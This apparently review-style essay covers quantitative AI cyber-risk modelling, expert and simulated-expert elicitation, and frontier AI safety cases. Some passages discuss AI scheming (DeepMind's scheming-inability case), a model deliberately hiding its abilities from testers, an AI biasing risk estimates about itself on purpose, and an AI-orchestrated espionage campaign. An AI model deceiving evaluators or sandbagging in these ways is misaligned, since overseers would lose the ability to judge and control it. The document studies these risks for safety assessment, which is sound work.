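Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the damage would grow about fivefold (1.5⁴), to $101 million.

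The modellers break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 types. They assume that every step must succeed, so they multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attack with five steps that each work 60% of the time succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raised each step's chance to 70%, the attack would succeed 17% of the time.

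Next, the modellers estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They use police and industry statistics from the past few years, case studies and an expert's review. This baseline matters because the same percentage increase does far more harm when the starting level is high. For this reason, GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* aims to measure the total before anyone decides how large an increase should trigger action. The data are poor because victims often don't report attacks and attackers don't publish their failures, which makes the chance that a given step succeeds especially hard to estimate.

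To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but with only three trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of false figures he would miss is 63%. The result is also weaker evidence if he tends to object to genuine figures too.

### Linking benchmark scores to each factor

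The fourth step is to choose benchmarks for estimating how much an AI model would change each factor. The cyber study used Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Because BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, the modellers had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

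They then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the value of a given factor if that task were the hardest an AI could reliably solve and attackers had full access to that AI. "Reliably" means more than nine times in ten. The answers link benchmark scores to risk, so anyone can later use a new AI model's scores to estimate its risk.

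The experts answered using a version of the Delphi method. In a classic Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, see the group's anonymous answers, and then revise their own. This version adds a discussion after the experts have worked alone. They meet online with experienced forecasters who question their reasoning, then submit new estimates in private. For each factor and task, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Asking for the range in this way is meant to reduce overconfidence.

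Making these estimates is a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms has ten factors, so with five tasks per factor, an expert may have to give 50 sets of estimates, twice. The modellers saved some effort by leaving out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. They invited 43 experts, and nine took part.

### Combining the estimates

Finally, the modellers turn each expert's answers into probability distributions and join them in a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram used for the kettle. Software then runs the network many times. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the damage. The results show how likely each level of damage is, given what the experts believe.

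For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the distribution depends on its lower limit *a*, its upper limit *b* and the best guess *m*:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

If the best guess is 10 and the limits are 5 and 60, the mean is 17.5. A long upper range therefore raises the estimate well above the best guess.

Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert preserves some of the links between factors, because an expert who is pessimistic about one may be pessimistic about the others. The network leaves out other links. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed. Such links affect how wide the range of results is. With four factors that could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be off by about a factor of four if the errors were independent, or by a factor of 16 if they all went the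 same way.

### What the cyber models found

Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the full set, the modellers used five simulated experts, each a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as a different kind of cybersecurity specialist. One human expert checked all the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values.

The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. One is the best AI of autumn 2025, when the top scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other is a future AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. The table shows the direction of the change from the baseline for the 2025 level.

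| Attackers, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Scenarios | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Invoice fraud by phishing | Up, with the largest rise of all |
| 2 | Data theft; theft and sale of login details | Up in both |
| 3 | Attacks that overload websites; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Up in the first two, down in the third |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones | Up in both |
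| 5 (top state operations) | Espionage | Down |

In the models, the risk rose further once AI could solve every task. No single factor drove the increase in every model, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The models also showed no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move on to larger companies.

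The two decreases are hard to believe, since a skilled attacker can stop using a tool that gets in the way. Murray and colleagues trace them partly to the simulated experts' view that AI would mislead attackers and slow them down, and partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the example above, if the best guess rises from 10 to 11 with AI but the limits narrow to 8 and 14, the mean falls from 17.5 to 11, and AI appears to cut the number of attackers by more than a third.

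For the one scenario that both groups assessed, human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two groups agreed closely on the chance that each step succeeds, with an average difference of 6% and none above 15%. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow because the quantities are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put each of three such quantities at half the human figure, their total risk estimate would be an eighth as large.

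The human estimates were also very uncertain, and the uncertainty grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. At least three quarters of the runs gave less damage than the average, which depends mainly on a minority of very bad outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* used a similar approach in a separate survey. A small group of experts considered what would happen if a particular AI capability for worm attacks became widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the yearly damage they expected rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

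### How to tell a good expert from a bad one

In the cyber study, every expert's estimate had equal weight, so one extreme estimate can change the average a lot. If eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks AI will multiply it by 50, the average multiplier is 7.3.

An alternative is to test the experts first. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. For *N* questions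 it is approximately

P(χ² > 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*))

where *pᵢ* are the four expected shares, *sᵢ* are the shares actually observed, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

The table shows two imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
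| Second expert | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |

The second expert was overconfident, because only six of the ten answers fell within the expert's ranges, which should have contained nine. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ones. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would get nearly seven times the weight of the second.

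Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises but did not use the results to weight the experts' estimates. They checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when they disagreed more with the group, as someone who takes disagreement seriously might. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It only measures how experts respond to disagreement, so the whole group could still be wrong. Some answers also suggested carelessness or fatigue. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI.

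Seed questions would catch some of these problems, but they have to resemble the real questions. A good score on questions about last year's ransom payments would show that an expert knows the field and can judge their own uncertainty, but not that they can judge what an AI that does not yet exist would do for a criminal. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that some skilled general forecasters match specialists on certain questions, but that nobody knows whether this holds for technical questions about AI misuse. Few people know both fields well. Nuclear weapons designers could at least count the surprises in their test records, but there is no comparable record for checking the judgement of experts on AI misuse.

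### Simulated experts as a substitute

Simulated experts can produce thousands of estimates cheaply. Murray and colleagues tested whether theirs behaved sensibly, and found that they distinguished easy Cybench tasks from hard ones, gave higher estimates for stronger attackers, and followed the trend of one of two groups of human experts. When the modellers described the same AI by its score on each of two benchmarks, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

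These tests mostly show that the estimates are consistent, and consistent estimates can still be wrong. The simulated experts were also sometimes inconsistent, predicting less help from an AI that could solve a harder task even though their instructions said it could also solve the easier ones.

The five AI personas also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is poor evidence that they were right. All five were based on one AI model and share its training and blind spots, so they are not independent reviewers. A second round of estimates usually improves a Delphi study with human experts, but it made no significant difference to the personas' estimates.

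Jackson and colleagues also worry that using an AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts, and its Cybench score was used to represent the best AI of the time, so it was helping to estimate how dangerous it was. A more capable AI might bias such estimates on purpose. The modellers reply that an AI estimator is much cheaper than human forecasters, so it only has to match them to be useful, and they call for more testing where the true answers are known.

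### From one AI model to the next

A large human study takes months to plan, run and analyse, by which time developers have often released a new model. SaferAI deals with this by asking experts about levels of ability instead of particular models. When a new AI appears, the assessor enters its benchmark scores and reads off the estimated risk. But AI models don't all solve tasks in the same order, so the assessor may have to decide which level fits a model that solves a hard task but fails an easier one.

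Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing something similar with uplift studies. Researchers would collect the results of past studies and fit an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

*U* ≈ *β*₁ × (first benchmark score) + *β*₂ × (second benchmark score) + …

For example, if uplift had risen by 0.3 for every 10 extra points on a biology benchmark, a new model scoring 20 points higher would have a predicted uplift 0.6 higher. Each type of danger would need its own benchmarks. Human studies would then be needed only as spot checks and whenever a prediction crossed a set threshold.

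There is not yet enough data to fit such an equation, since the published results in their review give only nine ratios, for several different tasks. The ratios also vary for reasons unrelated to the AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another trial of the same kind of task. That difference of 0.6 is almost as large as the 0.8 difference between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the second trial, so noise could easily hide the effect of a better benchmark score.

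A new frontier model also tends to score higher than every model used to fit the equation, so the prediction is usually an extrapolation, like certifying a warhead design outside the range of tested designs. An ability that appears suddenly, such as completing the last missing step of a task, would not show in the earlier trend.

Spot checks with human studies should include some models with low predicted uplift, chosen at random. If researchers ran these studies only when the predicted uplift was high, they would discover predictions that were too high but never those that were too low, which are the dangerous ones.

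### Comparing the forecasts with events

SaferAI estimates the harm to expect if AI reaches a certain level of capability. Predicting when that will happen requires a separate forecast of AI progress, and such forecasts can miss badly. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55% by that October. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives about 27% for October. The scores did not all come from the same testers, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

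An assessor who scheduled the next human study by extending the trend would have run it too late. SaferAI's conditional approach avoids this problem by using each new model's measured scores.

Murray and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. A month later, the cyber study estimated that the best AI of that autumn would reduce the damage from espionage by top state attackers. The campaign is another reason to doubt that estimate, although one campaign cannot refute an estimate of average yearly damage, and these attackers may not have belonged to the top group.

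A general rise in attacks would fit better, since most of the SaferAI models predict more attacks as AI improves, but a match in direction alone would be weak evidence. Suppose a risk model that predicts a large effect from AI gives a 95% chance of a visible rise in attacks within a year, and a rival that predicts a small effect gives 80%. A rise would then favour the first model by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Telling the two apart would require knowing how much the number of attacks or the damage had grown.

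Even a figure would be hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues point out that incident databases rarely record what part AI played, that sources disagree widely about damage, and that it is becoming difficult to find attackers who use no AI to compare against. Attacks can also increase because ransoms rise or the police have less success. And if attackers mostly use open models, which anyone can download, the best AI's score may be the wrong one to use. For this reason, Murray and colleagues recommend tracking the best open and closed models separately.

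They also suggest sharper tests. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock up a victim's data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would be strong evidence against the model. They also hope to publish predictions before new uplift studies begin. Such a study could test one part of a model, such as whether AI helps novices complete a particular step, but not the total damage.

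### Missing scenarios and false precision

The modellers' most obvious problem is their choice of benchmarks. Once an AI solves every task in a benchmark, further progress no longer changes the estimate. Murray and colleagues chose their two benchmarks partly because no model was close to a perfect score, but Jackson and colleagues report that more and more benchmarks are reaching that point. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing, which depends on it, was the scenario with the largest increase from 2025's AI. That increase rests on the simulated experts' general view that AI writes convincing emails. In an online discussion, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation. They are adding realistic simulated networks, transcripts of AI models at work and records of incidents.

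Critics also object that nine scenarios cover only a fraction of what could go wrong. Workshop participants thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds for this reason. The modellers accept that they left out entirely new kinds of attack, but reply that these are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That may be true of ordinary losses, but it is less convincing for rare disasters. The method also tends to underestimate rare disasters because experts give a range around the average, not a separate estimate for extreme cases.

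The total is still not a guaranteed minimum, because two assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities without being blocked by safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. They justify this by noting that people still get round the safeguards on the best models and that attackers tend to adopt AI faster than defenders. Nobody knows whether these assumptions raise the estimates by more than the missing scenarios lower them.

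One objection to detailed models is that they make guesses look like measurements. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, adding detail can make a model less reliable, because each new step needs another poorly supported number. A participant in the online discussion suspected it would be better to skip the model and ask experts directly about the outcome. Murray and colleagues recognize that experts who judge a whole attack at once can allow for routes the model omits, but judging a single step is easier and shows where the risk comes from.

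The main argument for numerical estimates is that people can notice when they are wrong. If experts forecast that damage will grow tenfold and it does not grow, someone has to revise the forecast, whereas a forecast of "significant" growth could fit almost any outcome. Publishing each factor also lets experts find exactly where they disagree. These are good reasons to write the numbers down, but they do not make the numbers accurate enough to compare with a legal limit on risk.

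Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models of the same danger, each with a different structure. If the models give different estimates of the yearly damage but all rank one defence above another, a company can still decide where to spend its money. The shared ranking would be weaker evidence if every model relied on the same nine experts or the same two benchmarks.

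## Safety cases for frontier AI and the confidence they can carry

A developer cannot decide whether to release an AI model from an estimate of yearly damage alone. A safety case sets out how test scores, risk models and expert opinions bear on that decision, so that other people can check the reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Many other industries now use it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their policies for frontier AI.

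### Claims, arguments and evidence

The simplest case for releasing a model is that it cannot do serious harm, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue this for cyberattacks. Claims in the template are statements about the model or the world. Evidence, such as a test result or an expert's opinion, supports the most specific claims. Arguments explain why the evidence supports those claims and why those claims support broader ones.

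Many arguments depend on a further assumption, which the developer states as a side-claim. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot find flaws in real software because it failed a set of hacking puzzles. This argument assumes that the puzzles are a good stand-in for real software.

The template's main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide it into one claim about conventional attacks and another about new kinds of attack. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, the model must not make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer gives the model puzzles like those in hacking competitions and compares its score with an apprentice's.

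| Claim | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below an apprentice on the puzzles | Test results, which a second reviewer checks | Tests of this model |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the testing, extra training on similar tasks, audits, trends in earlier models | Partly tests of this model |
| The puzzles and the pass mark reflect real attacks | Trials with people of different skill, expert estimates | Prior evidence |
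| The scenarios include the easiest ways to do harm | Published threat research, outside experts | Prior evidence |
| The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack | Plans for monitoring and emergency shutdown, the record of earlier models | Prior evidence |
| Conventional and new attacks together cover all attacks | True by definition | None needed |

The test score is therefore a small part of the case. Most of the other claims are about what the score means, and a perfect testing procedure would not make them true. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference is doubtful, since AI models sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

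Some of the prior evidence also goes out of date quickly. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could write that no earlier language model had led to a new kind of cyberattack, and that the best models were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose. Models have become far more capable since then, so a developer writing a case today would need new evidence for both claims.

Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about new kinds of attack, without an argument to connect them. This matters because the claim is that the model poses no such risk, while a plan to watch for new attacks shows only that the developer would respond to one.

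*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a February 2025 paper by Steve Barrett and five co-authors, gives an invented argument that would fill part of this gap. The argument is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no such attack would cause more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The seven days consist of one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. A side-claim is that these steps follow one another without delay.

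### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

Barrett and his co-authors judge this argument using Assurance 2.0, a strict approach to safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires every reasoning step to be deductive, so if the lower claims and the side-claim are true, the higher claim must be true as well. Any doubt must then be about a stated claim, not a vague reasoning step. The finished case should be indefeasible, meaning so well supported that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

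A good safety case can also supply the starting belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an assessor who is 95% confident that some software has no critical faults. If the software runs for a period without failures, this assessor can expect it to run about ten times as long again without a critical failure. The 95% confidence has to come from evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software.

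To decide whether evidence is strong enough to support a claim, assessors can use a confirmation measure, which compares opinion before and after seeing the evidence. One example is named after Keynes, although it differs from what he called the weight of argument:

Keynes(*C*, *E*) = log( *P*(*C* | *E*) / *P*(*C*) )

Here *P*(*C*) is the probability of claim *C* before the evidence *E*, and *P*(*C* | *E*) is its probability afterwards. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level. The model then fails the puzzles. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, while a model with it would still fail 30% of the time, because testers do not always draw out a model's full ability. The probability of the claim rises to

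0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.83

With base-10 logarithms, the measure is log(0.83/0.6), or 0.14. The table compares this result with those for a better test and for a more confident assessor.

| Probability before the test | Chance that a capable model fails | Probability after the test | Keynes measure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 83% | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 5% | 97% | 0.21 | 19 |
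| 95% | 30% | 98% | 0.015 | 3.2 |

The assessor in the last row ends up the most confident, but the low Keynes score shows that the test added very little to that confidence. However, an assessor who starts at 95% can never get a Keynes score above 0.022, however good the test is. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it depends only on how well the test separates the claim from its denial. Bloomfield and Rushby do not set a minimum score for either measure, so assessors have to set their own minimum to suit the possible harm.

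### Defeaters and residual doubts

Developers want their own safety case to succeed, so they may overlook its weaknesses. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report that a non-expert used the model to break into a power company. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a scoring program that marked correct answers wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim even if it is accurate, perhaps because the test puzzles are unlike real software.

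Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the case's top-level claim. Barrett and his co-authors recommend that outsiders join the search for defeaters and explicitly try to find flaws, as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

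A simple way to track progress on a safety case is to count how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, the team has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 6|8 means six of eight identified defeaters are resolved. The notation does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a team could improve its score by inventing doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each defeater so that reviewers can check them.

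Some doubts will remain. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. Engineers may have good reasons to expect no more than two on any mission, but a third is still possible. They should estimate how likely this is and how much harm it would do, then record whether they accept the risk.

This procedure is hard to apply to new kinds of cyberattack. If monitoring might miss such an attack, the developer has to estimate the likelihood and damage of something nobody has imagined yet. Barrett and his co-authors found no solution within Assurance 2.0 and suggested putting more emphasis on withstanding and recovering from an attack.

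### A published case under review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a real example. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked two necessary abilities: acting as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, a basic grasp of its own circumstances. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

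They rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They rated DeepMind's tests as moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weak confirmation that it would lack them in actual use, where it might have other tools or more information.

The number of tests also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose each failure is 1.5 times as likely for a model without the ability as for one with it. Eleven independent failures would then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 86, but three would have a ratio of about 3.4.

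The reviewers gave no probabilities of their own because they thought the numbers would be too subjective and the tests were too closely related. The main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine the tests from several angles, but that the ratings themselves were not directly useful.

The reviewers did not assess confidence in the case as a whole because too many defeaters remained. DeepMind had named several of these and expected its case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers could not establish whether the case had played any part in a release decision, so DeepMind may not have intended it for one.

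### Seven parts that must all hold

Assurance 2.0 also lets assessors combine their confidence in individual claims into a figure for the whole argument. Barrett and his co-authors tried this on a hypothetical argument that a developer could respond to a new attack within seven days. The argument has seven parts: the three claims about detection, revision and shutdown, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that there are no delays between the steps.

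If the parts are independent, the chance that all seven hold is the product of their probabilities. For 95% confidence in the whole, with the same confidence *p* in each part:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

The other method adds up the doubts. The chance that at least one part fails cannot be more than the sum of the chances that each one fails. To keep the total doubt to 5%:

7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

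By either method, the assessor must be about 99.3% sure of every part. A full safety case is much larger, and one with 100 parts would require about 99.95% confidence in each.

Barrett and his co-authors list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts does not need it, because it gives a minimum confidence for the whole argument however the parts are related. If the parts tend to fail together, for example because one overworked team is responsible for all of them, the true confidence can be much higher than either method gives. The last column of the table shows the extreme case.

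| Confidence in each of seven parts | Sum of doubts | Product | If all seven can only fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

A low figure means the argument is weak, but the claim could still be true. If detection took two days instead of one but revision took only four, the developer would still finish within seven days, even though one part of the argument had failed. For the same reason, these figures are not estimates of how likely the AI model is to cause harm.

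A more detailed argument can seem weaker, because each added claim brings some doubt. A shorter argument often leaves the same doubts hidden in unstated assumptions, so its higher confidence figure may be misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the figure for a detailed argument when its smaller steps have made it more rigorous. But the adjustment is a matter of judgement, and it gives a developer an easy way to reach a desired number.

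### What a second argument would add

The demand for 99.3% arises because a single failed part defeats the argument. A second independent argument for the same claim would provide a backup. If each argument has a probability *q* of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − (1 − *q*)². For this to be 95%, *q* has to be only about 78%. If each argument has seven independent parts, each part needs:

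0.776^(1/7) = 0.964

The assessor can therefore accept 3.6% doubt in each part instead of 0.7%, about five times as much. This advantage shrinks if the arguments share an assumption, as it did for the safety arguments about particle colliders. If one of the seven parts is common to both arguments and every part still has 96.4% confidence, total confidence drops from 95% to 93%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same part could never raise the total above 96.4%.

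A second argument for the seven-day response might be that the developer's contracts let an outside body cut off access to the model. This would help if the developer's staff were slow to act, but not if nobody noticed the attack, because both arguments depend on someone detecting it.

### Keeping ignorance separate from doubt

As the earlier example of two valves showed, a single probability does not reveal how much evidence supports it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use three numbers instead: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of favourable evidence and *s* pieces of unfavourable evidence, these are usually

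belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The untested valve has an uncertainty of 1, while the valve that closed in 500 of 1,000 trials has an uncertainty of 0.002, with belief and disbelief of 0.499 each.

Herd and colleagues provide separate rules for claims that must all hold, alternative routes to the same goal, and several pieces of evidence about one claim. Their worked example includes all three. With evidence of mixed quality, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Perfect evidence would raise the belief only to 0.86, because Herd and colleagues allow an uncertainty of 0.05 in each reasoning step. To raise it further, a developer would have to justify the reasoning better, since more tests of the same kind would not help.

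The numbers in the example are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to obtain because each reasoning step needs its own estimates. Some of the rules also assume that the evidence is independent, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. Suppose eight favourable results give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If an assessor counts two reports of the same eight results as separate evidence, the belief rises to 0.89 and the uncertainty falls to 0.11 without any new evidence. A different rule for dependent evidence avoids this, but the assessor has to recognise the overlap first.

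### Estimating confidence in each claim

All these methods need a starting figure for each claim. Barrett and his co-authors obtained theirs from a Delphi study in which 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replaced human experts. They assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and asked it for a probability. They then showed the copies a summary of the answers and asked again, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points.

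The test of the method used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme answers.

Calibration is only part of what makes a forecast useful. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. Assessors need a forecaster who can make this distinction to find the weak points of a safety case.

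The panel's estimates suggest that the template may have this problem. The panel gave each of seven defeaters a 62% to 73% probability of being valid. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might deliberately hide its abilities in a way that extra training would not reveal. If the estimates are taken literally and treated as independent, the chance that none of the defeaters is valid is about 1 in 3,700. This result mainly shows that the template is unfinished, and Barrett and his co-authors expect further work to resolve or reduce most of the defeaters.

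Repeating the whole procedure ten times changed the estimates by only a few percentage points. Barrett and his co-authors count this as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements vary more. But copies of one model can repeat the same mistake, and the weighting may make this worse. It gives more influence to copies whose answers change least between rounds, so a copy that keeps its answer despite good counterarguments counts for more than one that revises it.

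### Whether the numbers are worth having

Supporters of numerical confidence value it mainly for comparisons. Suppose an argument has three parts with confidence of 60%, 80% and 90%, which multiply to 43%. Raising the weakest part to 90% would increase the product to 65%, while making the strongest part certain would increase it only to 48%. The developer should probably work on the weakest part first, and this conclusion would hold even if the figures contained large errors. Barrett and his co-authors propose ranking defeaters in a similar way, by how likely they are to be valid, how much they would affect the case and how much work it would take to check them.

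*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that, of 19 practitioners interviewed about how they gain confidence in safety cases, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce complicated evidence to a single number. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that supporters of numerical methods usually demonstrated them with examples instead of controlled experiments or historical records, and that some methods gave implausible results. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate the figures to make a weak case look rigorous.

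Bloomfield and Rushby believe that Assurance 2.0 avoids the worst of these problems because assessors calculate probabilities only after checking that the argument is sound. They still recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems and warn against relying on the absolute values. Numerical confidence is therefore least trustworthy for the most dangerous systems, where decision makers would most want it.

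Goemans and colleagues decided against a numerical limit for acceptable risk because it would suggest more precision than current methods can provide. They still hope that developers will eventually attach probabilities to claims, since calling a claim simply "true" hides how confident anyone is in it. So far, such probabilities are useful for deciding what to investigate next, but nobody has shown that cases given 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

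### Testing at the end or designing from the start

Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which better calculations would not resolve. In established industries, engineers develop a safety case alongside the product, from the first design until it goes out of service. In most safety cases for frontier AI, developers instead argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, with testing as one step among many. If AI developers use the name "safety case" without following the method, they cannot cite its success in other industries as a reason to trust their own cases.

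Goemans and colleagues focused on release decisions, though a developer could add evidence from earlier stages, such as how it selected the training data. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out a deeper problem in their 2022 report. A safety case can only describe reasons for safety that already exist in the design, and machine-learning systems may lack the structure to provide them. For example, an engineer can explain why a valve closes when the power fails, but nobody can yet identify a comparable feature of a large language model that prevents it from writing an attack program.

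If that is right, developing the safety case earlier would improve the evidence about data, testing and management, but it would not provide the kind of explanation that supports confidence in an aircraft engine. The DeepMind reviewers reached a compatible conclusion, arguing that tests of a model's behaviour cannot on their own justify a decision in which a mistake could cause severe harm.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

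An inability argument fails once the developer can no longer show that the model lacks the ability. The developer can then delay the release or add safeguards as if the model were dangerous. Anthropic added such safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at higher levels. In February 2025, Barrett and his co-authors placed all current systems at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not provide useful help with, for example, biological weapons. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, which included stronger security against theft of the model and measures to stop people using it to develop such weapons. The company had not established that the model needed these protections, but said it could no longer rule out the need the way it had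 for every earlier model.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day, stayed at level 2. It had also helped participants less than Opus 4 did in the trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon.

A precautionary decision like this requires much less certainty than an inability argument. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage on average, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%:

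0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

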